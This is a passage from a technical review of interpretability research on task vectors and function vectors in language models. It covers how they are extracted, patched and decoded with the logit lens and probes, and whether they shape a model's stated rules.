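In the last row, the vector works better than the demonstrations it came from. In the row above, the vector recovers only about a third of the demonstrations' accuracy, an early sign that some tasks don't fit into one reusable vector.

θ captures something about the task beyond the particular words in the prompt. The researchers made 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, varying both the demonstrations and the dummy query, and vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks.

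### Task vectors against demonstrations

In these tests, the later layers had no demonstrations to attend to. The conflict experiment restored demonstrations, but for a different task from the one θ came from, and the models mostly followed the vector. Without the patch, they had followed the demonstrations 92 to 96% of the time. The result was similar for a third pair of tasks. When the demonstrations showed the next letter of the alphabet and the vector came from an upper-casing task, the models returned the upper-case letter 77% of the time.

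The list result, in which the vector for the first item overrode demonstrations of the last, is weaker evidence than it appears, because the three LLaMA models already returned the first item between 77% and 96% of the time with no demonstrations and no patch. Overwriting the arrow's state could simply have erased the "last item" task and returned the model to its default. The vector for "-ing" forms overrode past-tense demonstrations, and there the models had no such default to return to, since all seven scored 0% on the "-ing" task without demonstrations.

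The experiment also doesn't test two task vectors against each other at the same position. Patching in θ overwrites whatever the model had computed at the last arrow, so conflicting task information can come only from the demonstrations and the states at earlier positions.

### Finding the heads that carry the task

Todd and colleagues began with something close to a task vector. They averaged the state at the last token over many antonym prompts and added this average to the state in a prompt with no demonstrations. At layer 12 of GPT-J, this produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. The average state therefore contained some information about antonyms, along with everything else the model had written at that position. To find a stronger vector, they worked out which attention heads mattered.

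They first computed each head's average output at the last token for a task t:

ā_{ℓj}^t = (1/|P_t|) Σ_{p ∈ P_t} a_{ℓj}(p)

P_t is a set of 100 prompts, each with ten demonstrations, that the model completes correctly. Averaging over these prompts keeps what they have in common and reduces the influence of their particular words.

Next they spoiled the demonstrations by shuffling the outputs. With the antonym prompt from earlier, this could give:

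hot → empty, tall → cold, early → short, full → late, happy →

The words and format are unchanged, but no rule connects the pairs. The researchers ran the model on such a prompt p̃, replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer y rose. This is the head's causal indirect effect:

CIE(a_{ℓj} | p̃) = f(p̃ | a_{ℓj} := ā_{ℓj}^t)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

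Here f(p̃)[y] is the probability the model gives to y. A head that only registers the format, or the kind of word that serves as an answer, should score close to zero, because its output is about the same with or without shuffling. The researchers acknowledge that the control is imperfect, because a model can infer some tasks from wrong labels. For example, shuffling hides very little if every output is a past-tense verb. GPT-J still answered 39% of shuffled prompts correctly, on average over six tasks. The scores may therefore be too low for heads that help with such tasks.

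To rank the heads, the researchers averaged the effect over the shuffled prompts for each task and then over tasks:

AIE(a_{ℓj}) = (1/|𝒯|) Σ_{t ∈ 𝒯} (1/|P̃_t|) Σ_{p̃ ∈ P̃_t} CIE(a_{ℓj} | p̃)

For example, suppose the model gives "sad" a probability of 0.10 on the shuffled prompt above, and 0.16 after we replace head A's output with its antonym average. The indirect effect is 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06. On another shuffled antonym prompt, the replacement raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.20 to 0.22, an effect of 0.02. Head A's average effect for antonyms is then 0.04. If its average for past tense is 0.06, its score over the two tasks is 0.05. If head B averages 0.09 for antonyms and −0.01 for past tense, its score is 0.04, so it ranks below head A even though it has a larger effect for antonyms.

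The ranking therefore favours heads that help with many tasks. In GPT-J, which the researchers scored on 18 tasks with 25 shuffled prompts each, the top head had an average indirect effect of only about 0.053. In Llama 2 70B, the highest was about 0.037. No single head does much, which is why the final step adds several together:

v_t = Σ_{a_{ℓj} ∈ 𝒜} ā_{ℓj}^t

𝒜 is the set of top-ranked heads, and v_t is the function vector. For GPT-J, 𝒜 contains ten heads because accuracy levelled off at about that number for most tasks. Larger models use more, up to 100 for Llama 2 70B. 𝒜 is the same for every task, so the antonym and past-tense vectors differ only in those heads' average outputs.

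*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines how such contributions combine, using addition problems in which every answer is one too high. Each relevant head writes a different piece of the "+1" function at the equals sign, and the pieces add up to the whole function.

### Function vectors in new prompts

To test a function vector, Todd and colleagues added it to the state at the last token about a third of the way up the model, which is layer 9 in GPT-J. The averages below cover six tasks:

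| Model | Shuffled demonstrations | With function vector | No demonstrations | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These percentages count only queries that the model answers correctly with ten intact demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. Removing this filter made little difference. On 34 further tasks with no demonstrations, accuracy with the vector was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B.

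The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed "The word 'x', means", with a real word in place of x, it produced an antonym 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it. For example, with the vector it completed the sentence for "limitless" with "finite". The country-capital vector raised how often GPT-J named the capital after "When you think of x," from 7.4% to 72.4%.

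With the English-French vector added, GPT-J sometimes translated the word and then kept writing in French. Todd and colleagues take this to mean that the vector captures more than the demonstrated task of translating single words. However, in these sentence tests they added the vector again at every new token, which could also explain the continued French. In either case, "translate this word" would not fully describe the vector's effect on the model.

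### Why the vector is a trigger

A simple alternative is that a function vector just shifts one word's representation to another's, as in the well-known arithmetic on word embeddings. Antonyms rule this out. Suppose that adding a fixed vector v to a word's embedding w gave the embedding w′ of its antonym. Since the relation runs both ways, we would have:

w + v = w′ and w′ + v = w

Substituting the first equation into the second gives w + 2v = w, so v = 0 and every word would be its own antonym. The same argument applies to longer cycles. A "next item" vector makes GPT-J continue "Sunday" with "Monday", "December" with "January" and "z" with "a", but adding the same nonzero vector seven times could not lead from "Sunday" back to "Sunday".

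The effect of a function vector falls nearly to zero when the researchers add it after roughly two thirds of the layers, so the vector needs some of the later layers to work. A vector that only shifted the output would work just as well near the top of the model, since the residual stream would carry it straight to the output.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) shows this more directly in Gemma 2 2B, using abstract patterns whose third item repeats the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). Adding a function vector to prompts without demonstrations raised accuracy from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB. Switching off nine later heads that retrieve the answer reduced accuracy with the same vector to 13% and 29%. Random vectors of the same size left accuracy at 0.5%, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the gain.

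### Adding and subtracting tasks

If function vectors have separable parts, it should be possible to build one for a task by arithmetic. Todd and colleagues tried this on lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". First-Copy returns "Italy", First-Capital returns "Rome" and Last-Copy returns "France". To build a vector for the capital of the last country, they computed:

v(Last-Capital) = v(Last-Copy) + v(First-Capital) − v(First-Copy)

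The subtraction removes what First-Capital and First-Copy share, which should be "take the first item". In each cell below, the first figure is for a vector extracted directly from demonstrations of the combined task, and the second is for the vector built by arithmetic:

| Task on the last item | GPT-J | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 15% / 60% | 73% / 37% | 91% / 94% |
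| Past tense | 18% / 29% | 22% / 24% | 93% / 94% |
| Antonym | 2% / 7% | 26% / 17% | 43% / 47% |
| French translation | 16% / 6% | 32% / 12% | 13% / 17% |

For capitals in GPT-J, the composed vector outperforms ten demonstrations, which give 32%. The composed French vector, in the middle column, fails in all three models, although Llama 2 70B reaches 84% from demonstrations. Over all eight combined tasks in the experiment, the composed vector did at least as well as the direct one in Llama 2 70B, but not in the smaller models.

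Todd and colleagues suggest that choosing a word from the context and transforming it are separate mechanisms, and that a function vector can target each one. Of their results, this comes closest to showing a vector structured like a rule, with one part for "last" and another for "capital". But the test measures only whether later layers respond correctly to the combination.

### A whole state or selected head outputs

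The two kinds of vector are easy to confuse, and many later papers use the names loosely. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, write both interventions in one formula:

h_ℓ ← αh_ℓ + λv

For a task vector, α is 0 and λ is 1, so v replaces the state. For a function vector, both are 1, so v is added to the state.

| | Task vector | Function vector |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One prompt with a dummy query | 100 prompts, averaged |
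| Contents | Everything at the last arrow | Outputs of selected attention heads |
| Insertion | Replaces the state at the same layer | Adds to the state at one chosen layer |

A task vector is the whole state at the old prompt's arrow, so it may include information about "plum". If the patch works, the state contains enough to trigger the task, but the experiment doesn't show which part of it matters. A function vector narrows the source to a few heads, but it is added to the new prompt's existing state, so some of the success may come from what that prompt already supplies.

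The choice between replacing a state and adding one can matter a great deal. In GPT-J, replacing the state preserved most of the accuracy that demonstrations give. When Todd and colleagues added an averaged whole state, accuracy without demonstrations rose only from 5.5% to 9.5%. With shuffled demonstrations, which supply the format and the kind of answer, accuracy after the same addition reached 79.5%. The two studies used different tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the effect of an added state depends heavily on the surrounding prompt.

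Neither method works on every model. Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, using 11 word-pair tasks and searching every layer for the best place to insert the vector. Performance varied widely, and several model families showed no improvement or got worse. The high figures from 2023 therefore apply to particular models, and a failed extraction in another model may mean only that the method doesn't suit that model.

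### Removing the heads from ordinary runs

All these experiments inserted a vector into a prompt with misleading demonstrations or no useful ones. A model could respond to such a vector and still learn from real demonstrations in some other way. Testing this requires removing the heads while leaving the demonstrations intact.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Many researchers had regarded induction heads as the main mechanism of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt scored function-vector heads by their causal indirect effect on 26 tasks, then tested the models on 19 other tasks with ten demonstrations each. They disabled a head by replacing its output with its average output across all the tasks, which removes the information about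 the current task.

The top 2% of induction heads included few or none of the top 2% of function-vector heads. The two groups had no overlap in seven of the 12 models and between 5 and 15% in the rest. Still, the top heads of one kind typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for the other, so when the researchers disabled one kind, they spared the top heads of the other. Disabling induction heads without this precaution lowered accuracy more than disabling random heads did. When the top function-vector heads were spared, disabling induction heads in models above a billion parameters did about as little damage as disabling random ones. Disabling function-vector heads still caused a large drop when the top induction heads were spared. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

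Earlier studies had often measured instead how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more in all but the smaller models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found a similar split in three further models, including one that gained layers during training and one that runs some of its layers repeatedly. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt accuracy with demonstrations more than removing induction heads did. But in the model that gained layers and the one that repeats them, induction heads became more important for predicting tokens late in a long text.

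In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but none changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning simple copying helps the model develop the more abstract mechanism. They also consider that these heads may do both jobs at once, but removing function-vector heads that score low for induction still harms performance, which fits this explanation less well.

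This is good evidence that a model uses these heads when it learns from real demonstrations. It is less direct evidence about the vector, because disabling a head removes all of its output, some of which may be unrelated to the task.

Not all heads that respond to a task help the model perform it. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied three Pythia models that had to label pairs of numbers A or B under a hidden rule. Wang chose candidate heads differently from Todd and colleagues, by how directly each head pushes towards one label and how much this depends on the demonstrations. Some of these heads, the "writers", supported the correct label, while others, the "cancellers", worked against it. Switching off the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

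In the smallest model, on one family of rules, removing the writer heads lowered the score for the correct label by 0.25 (in log-probability relative to the wrong label). Removing the canceller heads raised it by 0.29, and removing both changed almost nothing. A test of articulation that disables heads could therefore miss two large effects that offset each other. The models were only 55 to 61% accurate on these tasks, where guessing gives about half, so the balance may be different in a model that has mastered the rule.

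### Triggering a task and describing it

The interventions show that these vectors are enough to start a task that the model can already do. Nadaf computes vectors in a third way, by subtracting the model's average state without demonstrations from its average state with them. Across 12 tasks, the steered model's accuracy correlated strongly with its accuracy when it had neither demonstrations nor a vector (between 0.72 and 0.87, depending on the model). This suggests that the vectors redirect existing abilities instead of supplying new ones.

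Todd and colleagues compare a function vector to a function reference in programming. A program can use the reference to call a function, but the reference doesn't contain the function's code. If the comparison holds, then under the shared-vector account, some other part of the model must turn the vector into a description of the task.

There is evidence that function vectors change with the prompt's format, whereas a vector that described the rule should stay much the same. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted vectors for seven relations, including antonyms, from three kinds of prompt: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal (almost unrelated in direction) between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

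The researchers also searched for heads whose outputs are similar for the same relation, regardless of format. They summed these heads' outputs into what they call concept vectors. In all four models, the top five such heads did not overlap with the five that had the largest causal effect on the answer.

They then added both kinds of vector to prompts that mixed antonyms with English-to-French translation. Without an added vector, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation of "salty" and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The antonym function vector from English open-ended prompts raised "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The function vector from French prompts mostly raised the beginnings of French antonyms, and the function vector from multiple-choice prompts raised an opening bracket by 53 points. The concept vectors raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points for all three prompt types. But they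 had smaller effects overall than the function vectors when the formats matched, and very little effect without demonstrations.

A model might therefore complete the pairs using its function-vector heads but name the relation using the heads that track it across formats, a possibility the simplest shared-vector account leaves out. The statement would then come from an internal representation of the rule, but not from the vector that drives the completions. Opiełka and colleagues measured only how the vectors changed the next word, so they did not test whether a model uses either set of heads when it states a rule.

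## Reading task vectors through the model's vocabulary

If a task vector contains a description of its task, the model's own vocabulary is an obvious place to look for it. The output layer normally reads only the final residual-stream state, but researchers can also give it a state from an earlier layer, or a vector they have extracted, and see which words score highest. This method, known as the logit lens, dates from 2020:

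s_ℓ = LayerNorm(h_ℓ) W_U + b_U

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and LayerNorm is the model's final normalization, which rescales every state to a standard size. W_U is the output matrix, with one column for each token in the vocabulary, and b_U is an offset that some models leave out. Without the offset, a token's score is the dot product of the normalized state and that token's column. For example, suppose the normalized state in a toy model is (1, −1), the column for "sad" is (0.9, −0.4) and the column for "glad" is (0.7, 0.5). Then "sad" scores 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 and "glad" scores 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the lens ranks "sad" higher.

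At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own prediction. At an earlier layer, it gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers. It has no trained parts, so it can't infer a rule by itself, as a language model used as a decoder might. But it may miss information that earlier layers hold in a format the output layer doesn't use.

### What the word lists contain

Hendel and colleagues applied the lens to their task vectors and published the top 20 tokens for four tasks in three models. Todd and colleagues did the same with function vectors in GPT-J and listed the top five tokens for six tasks. The table sorts some of these tokens into words about the task, possible answers, and everything else.

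| Task | Vector and model | About the task | Possible answers | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Task vector, LLaMA 13B | capital, cities, administrative | Paris, Madrid, London | its, Conc, Wars |
| Country to capital | Task vector, GPT-J | City | London, Paris, Berlin | New, West, South |
| Country to capital | Task vector, Pythia 12B | – | – | the, in, a, C, N |
| Country to capital | Function vector, GPT-J | – | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris | – |
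| Verb to "-ing" form | Task vector, LLaMA 13B | partici | reporting, Writing | cin, Lorenzo, Isabel |
| Verb to "-ing" form | Task vector, GPT-J | – | getting, storing, working | – |
| French to English | Task vector, LLaMA 13B | English, equivalent, translate | unclear | Mason, immer, Santi |
| Antonym | Function vector, GPT-J | negate, counterpart | wrong, lesser | destroy |

The lists depend heavily on the model. LLaMA 13B gives some words that describe the task, GPT-J gives mostly answers, and Pythia 12B gives mostly noise, even though Pythia's vectors also make it perform these tasks. As with capitals, GPT-J's function vectors for plurals and past tenses give mostly answers, such as "helmets" and "answered". But the English-to-French function vector gives only fragments and symbols.

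The LLaMA lists are the most interesting for the shared-vector account because they include words such as "translate" that never appeared in the prompt. As Hendel and colleagues point out, the model must have produced these words from the demonstrations. But such words are a small part of each list, and "translate" comes sixteenth for French to English, well below "Mason" and "immer". Some of the odd tokens recur in lists for unrelated tasks. "Isabel" appears for both capitals and "-ing" forms, and "gram" for both "-ing" forms and translation, which suggests that they reflect something general about the arrow's state. Which of the 20 tokens describe the task is also a matter of judgment, and there is no comparison with how many would seem to fit the wrong task.

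It also isn't always clear which category the words belong to. GPT-J's list for translation into English ("other", "name", "the", "true") could be noise or a sample of answers, since any English word is a possible answer. Todd and colleagues describe the antonym words as evoking reversal, but some are also possible answers, since "wrong" is the answer to "right" and "lesser" is the answer to "greater".

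### Rebuilding a vector from its top words

Even a sensible list of words may have little to do with what makes the vector work. Todd and colleagues tested this by building new vectors that favour the same words. They took the probabilities Q that the output layer gives for a function vector, kept only the k most likely tokens, and rescaled these to sum to one. Then they searched for a vector that decodes to the same probabilities:

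v̂_k = argmin_v CE(Q_k, D(v))

D(v) is the set of probabilities decoded from v, and CE is cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two sets match. The search succeeded almost perfectly. The decoded probabilities differed from their targets by at most 0.0145 in KL divergence, where zero is an exact match. The researchers then added each new vector to prompts without demonstrations:

| Task | Original vector | Matches the top 100 tokens | Matches all 50,000 tokens |
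|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalize | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

For antonyms, a vector that decodes to "lesser", "counterpart", "negate" and 97 other suitable words almost never produces an antonym. The test is a little harsh because the new vector's target gives no probability to any other tokens, whereas the original vector gives them some. The new vector therefore differs from the original in more than the information it lacks. Still, vectors with nearly the same top words can have very different effects.

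The French result is also informative. The top tokens are nonsense, yet matching the scores of all 50,000 tokens restores nearly the whole effect. Most of what the vector needs must therefore show up in the relative scores of thousands of tokens, which no one would notice by reading the top of the list. Capitals are the exception, since the top 100 tokens work better than the full set. There are only about 200 capitals in the dataset, so a vector that favours 100 suitable words may get a long way by narrowing the choice and leaving the country's name to do the rest. (The results for capitals also varied a lot between runs.)

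This complicates the idea of a shared vector. Suppose when a model is asked for the rule, it draws on the part of the antonym vector that favours "negate", while its completions depend on the rest. Both abilities would then use the same vector, but damage to one part could spoil the completions and leave the stated rule intact.

### Why answers show up in a task vector

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, offer an explanation for the lists of answers. They study a simplified transformer with linear attention, which skips the usual step of turning attention scores into proportions. Each prompt contains examples of a random linear function y = Wx, each written as an input, an arrow and an output. The first half of each model state stores inputs and the second half stores outputs.

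Dong and colleagues prove that training can lead such a model to form a weighted sum of the demonstrations at each arrow:

z = [α₁ Σ_i β_i x_i ; α₂ Σ_i β_i y_i]

The weights β_i determine how much each demonstration contributes, and α₁ and α₂ scale the two halves. For the antonym prompt, the weights might be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The second half of the vector would then be proportional to

0.1·cold + 0.2·short + 0.3·late + 0.4·empty

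where each word stands for its vector. To make a prediction, the model's last step reads the second half of the final state. If a researcher applies the same step to the task vector, it returns this mixture of answers, which should resemble other words of the same kind. A function vector averages over 100 prompts with ten demonstrations each, so it would blend about 1,000 answers, and a generic set of plural nouns or capital cities is what one would expect to see.

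Some evidence suggests that real language models do something similar. Dong and colleagues measured how much each connection between positions contributed to a model's answer. At layer 12, just before the layer where inserting a task vector worked best, the final arrow drew on the output words of all the demonstrations. Changing a late demonstration also altered the vector more than changing an early one, as their theory predicts for models in which each position can attend only to earlier positions.

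The explanation fits GPT-J well, but it doesn't fit LLaMA's "translate" or "preceding", which aren't mixtures of answers. It also doesn't explain why the same kind of vector decodes to noise in Pythia. Dong and colleagues take the lists of answers as a sign that practical models also divide their states into an input part and an output part. The lists are weak support for this, because Dong and colleagues had set out to explain them. A more direct test would check whether a task vector favours the particular answers in its own prompt over other answers of the same type.

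If they are right, a task vector is closer to a blurred demonstration than to a rule. A model could use it to state the rule, but would still have to work out how the blurred input relates to the blurred output. The shared-vector and separate-inference accounts would then differ less than they seem to, because the model would infer the rule in both, from a summary of the pairs in the first and from the original pairs in the second.

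### Steering toward answers that the lens doesn't show

Nadaf instead used the lens to look for the answer to each query. The study covers 12 tasks and six models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. Each task has eight prompt templates, such as "The opposite of X is" and "What is the antonym of X?". Nadaf made a separate vector for each template by the subtraction method mentioned earlier, using 15 queries with five demonstrations each and the same 15 queries without demonstrations.

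Nadaf then made two measurements. For steering, Nadaf inserted the vector into a prompt without demonstrations and counted the output as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens (five for most tasks). For the lens, Nadaf ran the prompt with neither demonstrations nor a vector and checked whether the first token of the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens at the best layer. A task-model pair passed either test if it scored above 10%.

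Nadaf expected to find cases where the lens showed the answer but steering failed. This happened in three of the 72 pairs, all in Mistral. In ten others, steering worked but the lens didn't show the answer. Both methods worked for 58 pairs, and both failed for one. Among the ten pairs where only steering worked, the biggest gap in a base model was for capitals in Llama, where steering reached 88% and the lens 5.6%.

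The 88% comes from the best of the eight templates, while the 5.6% is an average over all of them. Steering accuracy averaged 66.5%, so the gap remains large when both figures are averages. Using the best template rather than the average matters more for hypernyms (more general words, such as "animal" for "dog"). Base Llama averaged 8.5% on this task, below the study's own threshold, but this model-task pair still counts among the ten because one template reached 40%. The detailed results also include exceptions to Nadaf's claim that steering equalled or beat the lens for every task and model. On English to Spanish in base Mistral, for instance, the lens scored 100% and steering 92%.

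A larger problem is that the lens measured the unsteered model. For capitals in Llama, its score peaked at layer 32, the last layer, where the lens shows the model's own prediction. Base Llama named the right capital only 8% of the time without help, so the lens rarely found it. The low score shows that the unsteered model wasn't about to give the answer, but it is little evidence of how the vector produces the answer when added.

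Nadaf also applied the lens to steered runs. On capitals in base Llama, the score didn't rise above 7.8% at any later layer, and Nadaf concludes that the vector acts through channels the lens can't detect, for example by changing which positions later attention heads attend to. But this can't be the whole explanation, because if the steered model were about to output "Paris", the lens would have to show "Paris" at the last layer. Either the model usually outputs something else before the capital, or it uses a token that the check didn't accept.

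The choice of token could matter for the first-letter task too. Nadaf looked for the bare letter, such as "A", but Llama's tokenizer usually attaches the preceding space to a word. After "The first letter of apple is", the model would probably produce a single token containing a space and "A", which the lens check would count as a miss.

In Mistral, steering often made the answer visible through the lens. In the instruction-tuned version, it raised the lens score by about 91 percentage points for the colours of objects and by 100 for antonyms. Nadaf suggests that vectors in Mistral put the answer in a form the output layer can decode, while those in Llama and Gemma redirect later computation. However, the effect in Mistral varied by task, and the score for capitals barely changed.

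Putting the vectors themselves through the lens gave mostly noise. Depending on the model, 0.3% to 3.5% of the top 50 tokens matched any correct answer to the task. The past-tense vector in base Llama decoded to tokens such as "deo" and "aday", and the antonym vector gave fragments such as "ible" and "ward". For the first-letter task, most of the top tokens were single characters, but they couldn't have been right for every query because the same vector is used for all the words in the task.

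Nadaf takes this, together with the layers involved, as evidence that a vector encodes a process rather than an answer. Steering worked best at early layers, and the lens first showed the answer a median of 12 layers later. Todd and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their own experiments. But the lens might still show a name for the process, which Nadaf's count of correct answers would have missed.

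### Correcting the format and training a decoder

A layer might hold the information in a format that the output layer doesn't use. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls this representational drift and reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The tuned lens corrects for drift with a trained translator for each layer, which converts the state before it reaches the output layer.

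Nadaf used a restricted version:

T_ℓ(h) = (1 + δ_ℓ) ⊙ h + b_ℓ

It multiplies each number in the state by its own factor and adds an offset, and training brings the result as close as possible to the model's final state. Unlike the translator in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, it can't combine different numbers in the state. So it can't recover an answer that a layer stores in a rotated form, where each number in the final state depends on several numbers in the earlier one.

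The correction brought only one of the steerable but unreadable pairs above the threshold. The score for that pair, the first-letter task in instruction-tuned Llama, rose from 4.7% to 12.8%. The failure of such a limited lens seems to be a weaker negative result than the failure of one that could rotate the state, because a weak decoder can miss information that a stronger one would find. Nadaf argues the opposite. In four of the six models, the correction made the answer appear slightly less often on average, so it may not have suited this purpose.

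This analysis also starts with 14 unreadable pairs instead of ten, and 13 of them remain unreadable. The study doesn't explain why the starting counts differ. The reason may be a difference in scoring, because at least one of the extra pairs involves reversing the sentiment of a sentence, a task for which the first analysis used a different measure.

For a stronger test, Nadaf trained a small two-layer neural network to predict the answer from the model's state. The network trained on 80% of the inputs and was tested on the other 20%, which it had never seen in any template. Such a network could do well without finding anything about the query, for example by learning which answers are common. Nadaf therefore trained a second network on the same states with shuffled labels, a control that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. Each input received a random answer from the same task and kept it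 across all eight templates.

Suppose the real network has the right answer among its top ten guesses 40% of the time and the control 13% of the time. The difference, 27 percentage points, is called selectivity. Nadaf counted a case as decodable if the real network reached at least 10% and selectivity was at least 5 points. Five of the original ten cases passed:

| Task and model | Steering: average / best template | Logit lens | Network / control | Decodable |
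|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, Llama base | 67% / 88% | 6% | 40% / 13% | Yes |
| Hypernyms, Llama base | 9% / 40% | 2% | 44% / 18% | Yes |
| First letter, Llama instruct | 78% / 96% | 5% | 49% / 31% | Yes |
| First letter, Gemma instruct | 75% / 100% | 8% | 91% / 35% | Yes |
| Capitals, Mistral instruct | 27% / 54% | 6% | 12% / 1% | Yes |
| First letter, Llama base | 36% / 46% | 0% | 33% / 31% | No |
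| Object colours, Llama base | 36% / 48% | 2% | 82% / 88% | No |
| Object colours, Gemma instruct | 58% / 90% | 6% | 88% / 93% | No |
| Object colours, Mistral instruct | 69% / 88% | 7% | 88% / 99% | No |
| Synonyms, Mistral instruct | 37% / 44% | 9% | 5% / 4% | No |

Object colours show why the control was necessary. The task has only about eight colours, so a network that learns the list can cover nearly all of them in ten guesses without any information about the object. Without the control, Nadaf would have counted colours as decodable in all six models. But the result doesn't show that the state lacks information about colour, because when the control scores around 90%, the real network has almost no room to do better. Three of the five unread cases have this problem. Scoring only the network's top guess would be a better test.

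The network can also fail where the plain lens succeeds. For past tenses in base Llama, the network scored 5.6% and the lens 67.8%. For capitals in base Gemma, the network scored zero and the lens 93.3%. This is probably because most of these answers belong to only one input. If "Paris" was never an answer in the training data, the network has little chance of producing it for France. Its failures are therefore poor evidence that information is missing, especially for tasks with many different answers.

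The successes also need careful interpretation. If the first-letter scores were low because the lens check looked for the wrong token, a trained network would avoid the problem by learning to produce whatever token the labels contain. This could explain the jump from 8% to 91% in Gemma even if the encoding is ordinary. For capitals in base Llama, the network did best at layer 2, surprisingly early. Some of the test sets also contained only about ten different inputs. Even a clear success shows only that a decoder can extract the answer, not that the steered model uses it.

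### Whether an unreadable vector could still shape a stated rule

A model may be able to describe a task vector even if its own output layer can't decode the vector. Nadaf doesn't test this, but the experiments give several reasons to think it's possible.

The search was for answers such as "Paris", which completes "The capital of France is", but stating the rule requires a word like "capital". A state could fail the test for "Paris" and still favour "capital", as the LLaMA 13B vector did. Searching for task names would need only a different list of target tokens.

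But even that search would be hard to interpret with Nadaf's prompts, because they already name or describe the task. The lens might show "antonym" in the state simply because the prompt contains the word. In the vectors, the word could instead be missing because of how Nadaf made them. He subtracted prompts that name the task from prompts that name it and also include demonstrations, which should remove much of what the name contributes. This leaves what the demonstrations add when the model has already been given "What is the antonym of X?", which may be mostly the expected form of the answer or a stronger tendency to give one.

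The same problem affects the evidence that these vectors work across templates. In base Llama, antonym vectors reached 73.8% on the template they came from and 74.4% on the others. This shows that a vector doesn't depend on one phrasing, but every template indicated which task to do. In a harder test, Todd and colleagues' antonym vector made the model produce antonyms in a prompt for synonyms.

A vector can affect the model's words without being readable. In base Llama, the past-tense vector decodes to noise, but when Nadaf steers with it, later layers use it to produce the right verbs. Later layers could also turn an unreadable vector into the word "opposites" when a prompt asks for the rule. The lens skips those layers and shows only which next tokens a state makes likely, while a stated rule may take a dozen tokens or more. The Jacobian lens is designed to detect effects on later words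 too.

Even if a vector decodes to task words, the model may not use it to state the rule. LLaMA's vector may favour "translate" at the arrow, for example, but the model's stated rule could instead draw directly on the French and English words in the prompt. The swap experiment described earlier would test this if the vectors came from prompts that never name the task. Comparing the results for vectors that decode to task words with those for vectors that decode to noise would then show whether the lens output helps predict a vector's effect on the stated rule.

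## Rules that one reusable vector does not capture

The extraction methods work best on tasks such as giving a verb's past tense or a country's capital. Most of the models that misstated rules were working on a different kind of task, such as labelling an item HELPS when three of its attributes are low or medium. If a model forms no reusable vector for a rule like that, its misstatement is little evidence of whether it would use such a vector to state the rule if it had one.

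### Vectors that appear only where an answer is due

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* compares the information that lets a simple decoder identify a task with the information that makes a model perform it. The researchers used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and repeated the main tests on three Qwen3 models. In every prompt, they put "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each output so they could compare the same punctuation across tasks.

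They first trained linear decoders to tell from a single state which of 14 simple tasks the prompt demonstrated. Chance accuracy was about 7%. Once the prompt contained a full demonstration, the decoders were almost perfect at every formatting token, including the "Q" and the line breaks. Vocabulary explains some of this, since a list of countries looks different from a list of verbs, but accuracy stayed high for a group of tasks that shared vocabulary.

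The researchers then patched states from each kind of token into the matching token of a prompt without demonstrations, searching for the best layer each time. States from the colon after "A" restored accuracy on most tasks. States from the other tokens restored almost no accuracy, except on a few tasks such as choosing the first of five words. But a state from the colon after "Q" could partly restore a task when they moved it to the final colon.

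When someone asks for the rule after the demonstrations, the model may have no active vector at the current token and need to retrieve one from an earlier colon. But an attention head can read an earlier position only in the state it had on entering that head's layer. If the vector forms halfway through the model's layers, only heads in the later layers can retrieve it, and the model has only the remaining layers to turn it into words. When the model completes a pair instead, the vector is already at the token where it is needed.

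Information that identifies the task is available at every token, so a model might use that, rather than the vectors at the colons, to state a familiar rule. Swapping those vectors might then leave the stated rule unchanged, even though the model neither inferred the rule from scratch nor guessed it. But distinguishing antonyms from 13 other tasks takes much less information than describing an unfamiliar rule.

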